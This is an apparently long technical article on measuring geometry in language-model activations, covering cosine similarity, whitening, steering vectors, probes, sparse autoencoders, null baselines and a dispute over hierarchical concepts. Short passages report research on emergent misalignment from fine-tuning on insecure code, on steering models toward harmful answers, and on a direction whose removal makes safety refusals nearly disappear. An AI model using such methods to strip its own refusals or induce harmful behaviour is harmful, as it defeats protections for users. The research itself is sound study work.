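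Bouhsine's reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If training keeps every vector at length one, there is no arbitrary scale, and cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. Normalising the vectors after training on plain dot products doesn't fix the problem, because the arbitrary scale has already changed their directions.

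Because of normalisation, rotations are the only changes of basis in a transformer's residual stream that leave the model's function unchanged. Rotations preserve cosines, so cosines between residual stream vectors are well defined, provided a paper states whether they were computed before or after the learned gain.

### Whitening

Whitening corrects for the mean, the dominant coordinates and the choice of scale together:

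z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides the part of a vector along each principal component by the standard deviation along that component, so every direction has variance 1. In the earlier principal component analysis example, the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1) had variances of 8 and 2 along their two components. The first two points have a cosine of 0.6. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), in coordinates measured along the components, and their cosine becomes 0.

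The dot product of two whitened vectors is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the data. An invertible linear change of coordinates does not change this value, because μ and Σ change along with the vectors. A whitened cosine measures how similarly two vectors depart from the mean, given how much the data vary in each direction.

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so a direction that holds only noise counts as much as one that holds most of the variation. As with probes, adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ keeps the noisiest directions from dominating. Whitening can also make unrelated vectors look orthogonal, which matters in the dispute over hierarchical concepts.

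### Questions about length

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which sometimes matters. Reconstructing (3, 4) as (0.3, 0.4) gives a cosine of 1 but an error of 4.5, or 90 percent of the original vector's length. Distance is a better measure of reconstruction quality. Logits, attention scores and probe readings are dot products, so explanations of their size should use dot products too.

### Orthogonal vectors that all produce code

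Two steering vectors can be exactly perpendicular and still have much the same effect. A 2024 experiment started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. It then used gradient descent to search for other vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, with a projection after every step to keep each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones. The search produced 1,558 vectors in the model's 2,048-dimensional activation space before their lengths shrank towards zero. The write-up calls them all coding vectors, but in its examples only about the first 800 reliably produced code. Most of those after about the 1,030th led to refusals or other behaviour.

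These vectors might all point slightly towards one true coding direction d. To see how many could do so, take m vectors θ₁, …, θₘ of length one. Let each have a dot product of at least δ with d and at most ε with any of the others, where ε is less than δ². Their sum S has a dot product of at least mδ with d, and this can't exceed the length of S, so

m²δ² ≤ ‖S‖² ≤ m + m(m − 1)ε

Dividing by m and solving for m gives

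m ≤ 1 + (1 − δ²) / (δ² − ε)

For δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, at most 12 vectors fit, regardless of the width. A comment on the experiment gives a looser limit of 23 because its expansion of the square includes each pair of vectors once, when each pair should appear twice.

If the vectors are exactly perpendicular (ε = 0), at most 1/δ² of them can have a cosine of δ or more with the same direction. So 800 perpendicular vectors can't all have a cosine above 0.035 with one direction. That is only 1.6 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions, which is 1/√d, or 0.022 at this width.

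Length could make up for such small cosines. The new vectors were up to about 20 long, compared with 7 for the original, and the ones shortened to 7 stopped producing code. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 extends 0.7 along d, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. The averages also fit this explanation. The average of the first 20 vectors was only about 20/√20 = 4.5 long and produced no code, but averages scaled back up did. However, roughly one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would also extend at least 0.7 along d, so if this explanation is right, about that many should make the model write code. That rate seems high and would be easy to test.

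Another explanation is that the model has many separate directions for coding because coding is a common behaviour. Rarer behaviours should then have fewer directions, but the experiment eventually found about 800 vectors each for posing science problems and for answering as an alien species. The vectors might instead be adversarial, working by producing activations unlike any in training. Their length supports this, although they worked on prompts that the search hadn't used.

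Non-linearity is probably part of any explanation. When a small vector is added to the stream, the change in any smooth measure of coding depends only on the vector's dot product with the measure's gradient. This may not hold for long vectors that pass through eight more layers.

Orthogonal substitutes aren't always available. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems. At layers 14 and 15, they trained a second vector perpendicular to the first, but it didn't match the first's performance at either layer. It may be harder to make a model solve problems correctly with a vector than to make it switch to code.

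### What later layers amplify and ignore

Adding a small vector v to the residual stream changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the stream. Suppose J multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 20. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) have a cosine of 0.99, but their effects, (1, 0) and (0.99, 2.8), have a cosine of only 0.33. If J instead multiplies the second coordinate by 0, (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine of 0.2 but exactly the same effect. The cosine between Ju and Jv is therefore a better guide to whether u and v affect the logits in the same way. For large vectors, the approximation may not hold, so it is better still to run the model with each vector added and compare the changes in the logits.

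Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never identify a unique steering vector, because adding a direction that J sends to zero changes nothing. The algebra is correct, but their measurements are weak evidence that such directions are common. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding to v a random perpendicular vector of the same length changed the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. We would expect that ratio if every direction mattered equally, because the replacement moves the activation √2 times as far, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. The perpendicular vector also changed the logits 85 to 105 percent as much as v did.

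They also compared mean differences with first principal components. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers rated the resulting texts about the same. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point in partly opposite directions, so the similar ratings may mean that neither changed the text much.

### Probes and steering vectors for the same concept

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared probes for the values a text emphasises with steering vectors for the same values, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average absolute cosine similarity between them was 0.025 to 0.037, compared with about 0.012 expected for random directions. The paper concludes that detection and control occupy different subspaces.

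That conclusion goes further than the cosines allow. For a single concept with mean difference Δ, the best filter Σ⁻¹Δ can be almost perpendicular to Δ itself. If κ is the ratio of the largest variance within a class to the smallest, the cosine between them can be as low as

2√κ / (κ + 1)

This is 0.2 for κ = 100 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000. Whitening with the within-class covariance turns both vectors into Σ^(−1/2)Δ, as long as we transform the probe's weights so that its scores stay the same. Comparing probes and steering vectors after whitening would therefore be a fairer test.

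Two good probes for the same property can have a low cosine similarity. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted regularised probes to two halves of a dataset and found a cosine of 0.29 between them. On new items, one probe scored a random positive above a random negative 96 percent of the time, and the other did so 91 percent of the time. The mean differences from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82 and separated the items about equally well. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes two nearly perfect detectors with a cosine of 0.11. It also found near-chance cosines between detection and steering directions for both output format and hallucination. These cosines did not show that the steering direction for format was a nearly perfect detector while the one for hallucination was mediocre.

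High cosines can also mislead. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used the average of several probes to steer which of two conflicting instructions a model obeyed. A single probe trained on the pooled data had a high cosine with this average but steered less well. The direction that best separated the classes raised the paper's success score to only 0.156, compared with 0.530 for the average.

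A more direct remedy is to measure which directions affect the output and train the probe using only those directions. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this lowered median probe accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, but the probes steered much better, often about as well as mean differences.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Cosines between finished steering vectors have predicted their effects poorly. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 but performed similarly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors from different datasets in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering had no effect on that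 model's behaviour.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven directions for different kinds of refusal, with pairwise cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusal rates in much the same way, partly because the rates approached their ceiling. But when the safety direction was removed, safety refusals nearly disappeared, while the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Pairwise cosines of 0.5 can arise when each vector has a cosine of about 0.7 with one shared direction and the rest of the vector is specific to its kind of refusal. Vectors that seem equivalent when added can therefore have different effects when removed.

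Cosines within the training data are more useful. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation differences for individual examples had high cosines with their average. Steering also moved fewer test examples the wrong way in these cases. The share that moved the wrong way ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours. The larger effect may be partly due to the length of the average difference, which is shorter when the individual differences disagree and partly cancel. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the length of the average difference did not predict success across 50 behaviours.

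This agreement applies to a behaviour as a whole and may not help with single prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested whether prompts with similar difference vectors needed similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

### Comparing sparse autoencoder features

Each latent (dictionary entry) of a sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and uncorrelated activations, or a cosine of 0 and perfectly correlated activations, even if the autoencoder reconstructs its input exactly. For example, two latents might share a decoder direction but respond to different kinds of text. The paper treats similarity of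 direction, activation and effect on the output as separate questions, and recommends no single measure for all purposes.

Decoder cosines also miss the combined effects of features. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that features can jointly activate a later feature even if each has a low cosine with it. For example, a hundred mutually perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of only 0.1 with a target vector and still add up to a multiple of it.

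Cosine similarity gives some information about a latent's causal effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.657 between how close a latent's decoder direction was to the target feature and how specific the effect of removing that latent was. This leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a latent can have a decoder direction close to the target feature and still almost never fire, because other latents activate instead, so removing it changes almost nothing.

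## Random baselines for geometric claims

Random directions are the simplest baseline for a cosine, but a weak one. A null distribution describes the values a measurement would take if the claimed structure were absent. Researchers can build one in several ways, each of which keeps some of the real system's structure and destroys the rest. A result outside the null distribution is evidence only that something in the destroyed structure matters, and that may not be the structure claimed.

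| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors | The width | Everything else about the data | Two vectors are closer than directions drawn evenly from the whole space |
| Random vectors with the data's covariance | Variances and correlations | Links to labels, clusters and other finer structure | Two vectors are closer than the data's dominant directions would make them |
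| Shuffled labels | Every activation | The link between activations and labels | The activations carry information about the label |
| Coordinates permuted separately in each condition | Lengths and distances within a condition | The match between coordinates in different conditions | Different conditions share directions |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the text and sometimes the scale of the weights | Everything learned | Training produced the structure |

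Nulls lower in the table are usually harder to beat, but they also test different claims.

### A cosine of 0.08

Suppose two directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have a cosine of 0.08. Cosines between isotropic random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.0156 here, so 0.08 is 5.1 standard deviations from zero. Only about one random pair in 7 million would have a cosine that high.

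But real activations vary unevenly. Suppose 100 principal components have a variance of 20 each and the other 3,996 have a variance of 0.5. For two random vectors with this covariance, the dot product has a variance equal to the sum of the squared component variances λᵢ², and the average squared length is the sum of the λᵢ. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about

√(λ1² + λ2² + …) / (λ1 + λ2 + …) = 202 / 3,998 = 0.051

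Now 0.08 is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and about 11 percent of random pairs would be at least that far from it.

The answer also depends on which vectors are random under the null. If one direction v is fixed and only the other vector is random, the standard deviation of the cosine is the square root of the variance along v divided by the total variance. This is 0.071 if v lies along one of the 100 large components, so a cosine of 0.08 is unremarkable. If v lies along one of the small components, the standard deviation is 0.011, and the same cosine is about seven standard deviations from zero.

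To draw random vectors with a chosen covariance Σ, researchers can multiply isotropic normal vectors by Σ^(1/2), which reverses whitening. They can also take differences between randomly chosen activations, which preserve more of the data's structure and suit claims about steering vectors. For directions taken from weights, such as the rows of a feed-forward matrix, the covariance should be computed from comparable rows.

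### The best of many comparisons

A cosine of 0.08 also means less if it is the highest found in a long search. Among 5,000 isotropic random directions, about two of the 12.5 million pairs would have a cosine above 0.08. With the uneven variances in the example, the largest of just 1,000 cosines would typically be about 0.16.

A p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts the first i findings. For p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni at the 0.05 level accepts only the first,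 while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three.

Neighbouring layers give similar results, so a Bonferroni correction that counts each layer as a separate comparison can be too strict. A good alternative is to repeat the whole search on shuffled data many times, record the best result each time, and compare the best result on the real data with those. With K shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(K + 1), so 200 shuffles can give 0.005 at best. A Bonferroni correction for 35 comparisons at the 0.05 level needs at least 699 shuffles.

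### Shuffled labels and control tasks

When activations have many coordinates and there are few examples, even random labels produce large effects. Suppose 100 activations of width 4,096 have a variance of 1 in every coordinate, and a researcher splits them at random into two groups of 50. The difference between the group means will have a length of about √(4,096 × 2/50) = 12.8, a fifth of the typical activation's length of 64. A linear probe can separate the two random groups perfectly on its training examples. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis, including any choice of layer, shows how much of a result could arise by chance.

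If the data contains groups, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole groups. For example, if a dataset has 20 sentences on each topic and every sentence on a topic has the same label, a probe may succeed by recognising topics. Shuffling labels between individual sentences would give sentences on the same topic different labels, making the null too easy to beat. Sequences need similar care, because PCA can produce smooth curves even from a random walk. For claims about a hierarchy of concepts, the researcher can run an equivalent test by shuffling which concepts belong under which.

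Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second, so accuracy alone was not enough to determine which layer represents parts of speech better. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but did not necessarily do so.

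### Permuted coordinates

Shuffled labels can show that a layer contains information about a property, but not that the property has the same direction in different situations. Zeng and Wang (2026) needed to test both in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They gave language models a game in which each of four nonsense words had a correct response, left or right. At unannounced points, a hidden rule reversed the correct response for every word. A model that had learned how the game worked could use one mistake to correct its answers for the other words too.

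The researchers sorted the activations into eight conditions according to the current rule, the response and the reward. They tested whether a linear classifier could read the rule by comparing its performance with a baseline from shuffled labels. To test for a shared direction, they paired each condition under one rule with a condition under the other, computed the difference between the mean activations in each pair, and averaged the cosines between these differences. They tried all 24 possible pairings and called the highest average the parallelism score.

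The null permutes the coordinates independently in each condition. This preserves every distance within a condition, but coordinate 5 in one condition may now correspond to coordinate 200 in another. The best of 24 pairings is again chosen for the permuted data, so the null includes the advantage of that choice.

This null is fairly easy to reject, because the permutation destroys everything the conditions have in common. A few coordinates with large values in every condition would also produce a match that disappears under permutation. The comparison between sessions is better evidence, since all sessions are likely to share such features. The parallelism score for the rule was 0.081 higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.048 to 0.114) in sessions where the model corrected its answers for words it had not yet seen under the new rule. Zeng and Wang tested this difference by shuffling which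 sessions counted as successful, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for the 35 ways of splitting eight conditions into two equal groups.

### Untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders can score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three versions of those models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. The other two used new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token had no consistent vector.

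The autoencoders often reconstructed activations from trained and random networks about equally well. The researchers also sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent using texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated it too. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks, while the noise control scored near chance. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models, where random networks scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that description scores separated trained from random networks, but their transformer had only one layer.

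A likely reason for the similar scores is that a random network still gives each token a consistent starting vector, so a latent can respond to one particular word. Such a latent is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. Trained models therefore seem to contain more abstract latents, but the description scores don't reflect this difference.

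The type of random network matters. Networks with weights redrawn at the trained scale resembled trained networks more closely than networks from before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the size of the weights controls how activations grow between layers. Some measurements make no sense for a random network. One common score is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, but a random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

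Random weights are the wrong null for one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The paper investigates why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It takes the dot product of the first training step with the gradient of the model's preference for harmful over harmless answers, which predicts how much that step will increase the preference. Gradients in a randomly initialised network are orders of magnitude larger than in the trained model, so the comparison would mostly reflect the numerical behaviour of an untrained network.

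Nadaf instead kept the trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model and replaced the training step with a random direction in weight space. The cosines between random steps and the gradient had a standard deviation of about 0.000009. The step for insecure code had an average cosine of 0.0194, more than 2,000 times that standard deviation. But ordinary, harmless chat gave 0.0235, and insecure code with mismatched prompts and answers gave 0.0317. A cosine far above the random baseline therefore showed only that a step came from real text.

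A much closer comparison used the same insecure code presented as teaching material. The cosine was 0.0014 higher for the version without the teaching context, and the underlying dot product was higher in 69 percent of 75 prompt groups. The p-value was about 0.0001, the lowest the test could give. However, the fine-tuned models' answers did not show the same effect. Models trained on the version without the teaching context gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and models trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

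### Random perturbations and steering controls

A better random baseline overturned one conclusion about sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Gurnee replaced GPT-2 activations with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions and found that the model's predictions changed much more than when he moved the activations the same distance in a random direction. The model seemed unusually sensitive to the directions of the reconstruction errors. Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim used random perturbations that better reflected how real activations vary, and the errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

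Isotropic perturbations are a weak comparison because they mostly fall in directions along which activations barely vary. In the example with 100 large components, an isotropic vector has on average 2.4 percent of its squared length in those components, while a vector drawn with the data's covariance has about half. If later layers respond mainly to the large components, the isotropic vector will have little effect.

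The same problem affects random vectors as controls for steering. To find directions for a reckless or careful speaker, Nadaf had the model read the same responses after two descriptions of the speaker. He then extracted a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers. Adding the leading direction at increasing strengths raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to 45.4 percent, while a random vector of the same norm had no such effect. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut harmful answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5 percent.

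These controls show that the results do not come from adding any vector of that length or removing any four dimensions. But a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional stream contains on average only 0.08 percent of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the random subspace does not take out the same share of the stream as removing the real one. Each control also used only one random draw. Many draws with the data's covariance would be a better test. Another option is to match the vectors' strengths by how much they disturb unrelated predictions, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

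A random control also can't show that an effect or a similarity is specific to one concept. Nadaf extracted speaker subspaces separately from medicine, finance, sports and code. Their overlap, measured as mean squared cosine, averaged 0.513, or 657 times the value for random subspaces. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across the same domains, at 0.801. To show that the speaker subspace was not just a style subspace, Nadaf compared the two directly and found an overlap of 0.182. That is well below 0.513 but still more than 100 times the random value, so the two are related.

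Processing the data can also raise the null value. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning on bad advice had shifted the activations of three models, after removing a component common to all three. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, compared with an expected 0.014 for isotropic vectors. Matched random changes to the model's weights gave 0.11 after the same processing, so 0.11 is the fairer baseline.

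### Similarity between networks

Two networks can have different widths and axes, so researchers often compare how each arranges the same n inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score for this. If X and Y contain the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the mean subtracted, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is 1 when the activations match apart from a rotation and a change of scale. When they are unrelated, it isn't 0. For independent isotropic activations of width d, the numerator is about nd² and the denominator about nd(n + d), so

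CKA under the null ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the null value is 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Real activations usually have a lower null value because their variance is less evenly spread. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the null value depends on the ratio of width to sample size, so wider networks can look more similar merely because they are wider.

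Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the maximum. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the maximum tends to be higher than for two shallow networks even if the networks' representations are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling which input in one network goes with which input in the other. They repeat this 200 times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

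max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all layers and then take the maximum. Calibrating each pair before taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation.

They used this method to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Following the original protocol, they compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another score that compares the whole arrangement of points, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

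Scores based on nearest neighbours still showed convergence after calibration. Mutual k-nearest neighbours measures the share of each input's k closest inputs that two networks have in common. Its null value is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Inputs had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

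### Astronomically small p-values

A test that shuffles the inputs checks only whether two networks have anything in common, so almost any shared feature is enough to pass. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the neighbours of 2,048 web texts in 24 open language models. In their null model, every text's ten neighbours in each layer are random, so two layers agree on about 0.5 percent of them. They put the probability of at least 40 percent agreement under this model at about 10^−143,449.

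That number comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable at about 800 standard deviations from the mean. A bound suited to rare events gives roughly 10^−14,000. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because nobody would expect trained networks to choose neighbours at random. Two layers that both grouped texts by language or length would be enough to reject the null. Wolfram and Schein call it a "very strong" null model, which here means that it makes a very strong assumption. Nadaf similarly warns that when a quantity hardly varies, a difference of a few percent can look huge when measured in standard deviations.

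Wolfram and Schein also tested whether layers at similar relative depths are more alike than other layers. For each pair of models, they made a grid of the similarities between all their layers and compared cells near the diagonal with the rest. A standard t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it assumes the cells are independent, which they aren't, because adjacent layers have similar activations. They therefore cut each grid into overlapping 5 by 5 blocks and built random grids from them, which preserves the similarity between adjacent layers. The largest p-value was then 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 by 10 blocks. These p-values are much stronger evidence than 10^−143,449, because this null hypothesis could plausibly have been true. The claim was that every pair of models shows the pattern, so the largest p-value is the relevant one and needs no correction for the number of pairs.

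Random strings of characters showed why the pattern of similarity across layers matters more than the amount. These strings also had similar neighbours in the early and late layers of different models, because strings with the same last few characters were close together. But the most similar layers were not consistently at corresponding depths.

### When a null is too strict

A null can be too strict if it contains the effect being tested. If a set of reviews differs mainly in sentiment, the sentiment direction will lie among the top principal components, and random vectors with the same covariance will often point partly along it. In the earlier example, two standard deviations from zero is a cosine of 0.14 for a direction among the large components, compared with 0.03 under the isotropic null. Estimating the covariance from general text, where sentiment accounts for less of the variance,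 reduces the problem.

A similar objection applies to baselines from untrained networks. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, so a latent that responds to one word describes that network correctly, and it can describe a trained network just as correctly. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. If a trained network's latent doesn't beat this baseline, there is no evidence that training produced it, but the latent may still be real.

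Some permutation tests are too strict because they have too few possible shuffles. Nadaf tested whether four speaker subspaces and four style subspaces were interchangeable. Eight subspaces can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014, however distinct the subspaces are. With a Bonferroni correction for four such tests, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can calculate this limit before they collect any data.

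## A disputed case: the geometry of hierarchical concepts

In 2024 and 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether a language model's geometry encodes the fact that a mammal is a kind of animal. One group reported a simple pattern in the model's vectors, and the other found what looked like the same pattern in random data. Much of the argument was about which null to use.

### The claim

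Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a model, where a token's logit is the dot product of the final normalised stream λ with the token's unembedding vector γ. As with an attention head's queries and keys, any invertible matrix A can change the coordinates of both:

g = A(γ − γ0), ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ

The new dot product ℓ · g equals λ · γ − λ · γ0. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the model's predictions don't change. Because the predictions don't determine A, Park and colleagues chose it based on what concepts mean. They wanted a causal inner product, a dot product that makes two concepts orthogonal if each can vary without the other, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject. In practice, they whitened the unembedding vectors.

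In their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one kind of animal and another. They derive that such a vector has the same dot product with every animal token and, for a suitable γ0, a dot product of 0 with every other token. This also gives the vector a natural length. The main prediction is

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

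The difference mammal − animal separates mammals from other animals. If the animal vector had a component along this difference, adding the animal vector would also change the odds that the animal is a mammal. With animal = (2, 0) and mammal = (2, 1), the difference is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to animal. The animal and mammal vectors are far from orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.89.

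Park and colleagues also claim that the vectors for the categories of a natural concept form a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Their proof assumes that the model can produce any set of probabilities for the categories. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no direction along that line could make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird.

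### The tests on Gemma-2B

Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. For each concept, they collected the tokens that fall under it and estimated a vector with a regularised form of Fisher's linear discriminant. The cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to 0, as predicted. They found the same for verbs and in Llama-3-8B. When they centred the unembedding vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

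They also calculated how adding a unit vector for a parent contrast, such as plant to animal, would change the logit differences between pairs of tokens.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Child contrast | Change for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
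| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The table is weak evidence, because random data would give similar numbers. Each change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two whitened tokens, whatever the text. Whitened tokens have variance 1 in every direction, so for random pairs this dot product averages 0 with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, much like the child contrasts. The large changes are also weak evidence, because the researchers measured them on the same tokens they used to estimate the vectors. Two random sets of 50 tokens would give a change of about √(2 × 2,048 / 50) ≈ 9.

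A test on held-out words is more informative. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70 percent of a concept's words and projected the other 30 percent onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1. The projections were close to 1 for held-out words and close to 0 for random words. When they randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among tokens, the projections for held-out words also fell to about 0. Words under the same concept therefore share a component that the estimation procedure didn't create.

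### Emotions, nonsense and random matrices

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (late 2024), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged the original results. They ran the original code on word lists that shouldn't show the pattern. One list grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. In the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, the joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis. The researchers had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.

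Another list had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". These categories also gave similar orthogonality plots and formed simplices. The animal categories still showed both patterns when Gemma's unembedding matrix was replaced with a random one.

A reader commenting on the post asked how the orthogonality plot could have looked different. The mammal words help determine both the animal vector and the mammal vector, so they score high on both axes by construction. In 2,048 dimensions, the average of 100 random whitened tokens has a length of about √(2,048 / 100) ≈ 4.5, so the projections of those tokens onto its direction also average about 4.5. The projections of all other tokens average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A nonsense category therefore appears as a clearly separate cluster if the plot includes the words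 that defined it.

### Six tokens and an invented hierarchy

Golechha and colleagues also gave a small example in which any hierarchy passes. Suppose a model of width 6 has six tokens, a to f, with linearly independent unembedding vectors. Whitening makes the six vectors orthogonal, and we can scale them to length one. Now call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call a alone a "lant". These categories mean nothing, but if each category's vector is the average of its tokens,

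blegg · (lant − blegg) = (a + b + c)/3 · a − ‖(a + b + c)/3‖² = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The post defines blegg as the sum a + b + c, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, so this relation holds only with the average. The example also skips the centring step of whitening. Centring would give every pair of tokens a cosine of −0.2, but the relation would still hold.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that they will still be nearly orthogonal, with cosines of around 1/√2,048 ≈ 0.022. Whitening does guarantee this on average. If all the whitened vectors have the same length, the mean squared cosine over all pairs is almost exactly 1/2,048, whatever the model has learned. But individual pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", can still have a high cosine.

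### Why a few points almost always form a simplex

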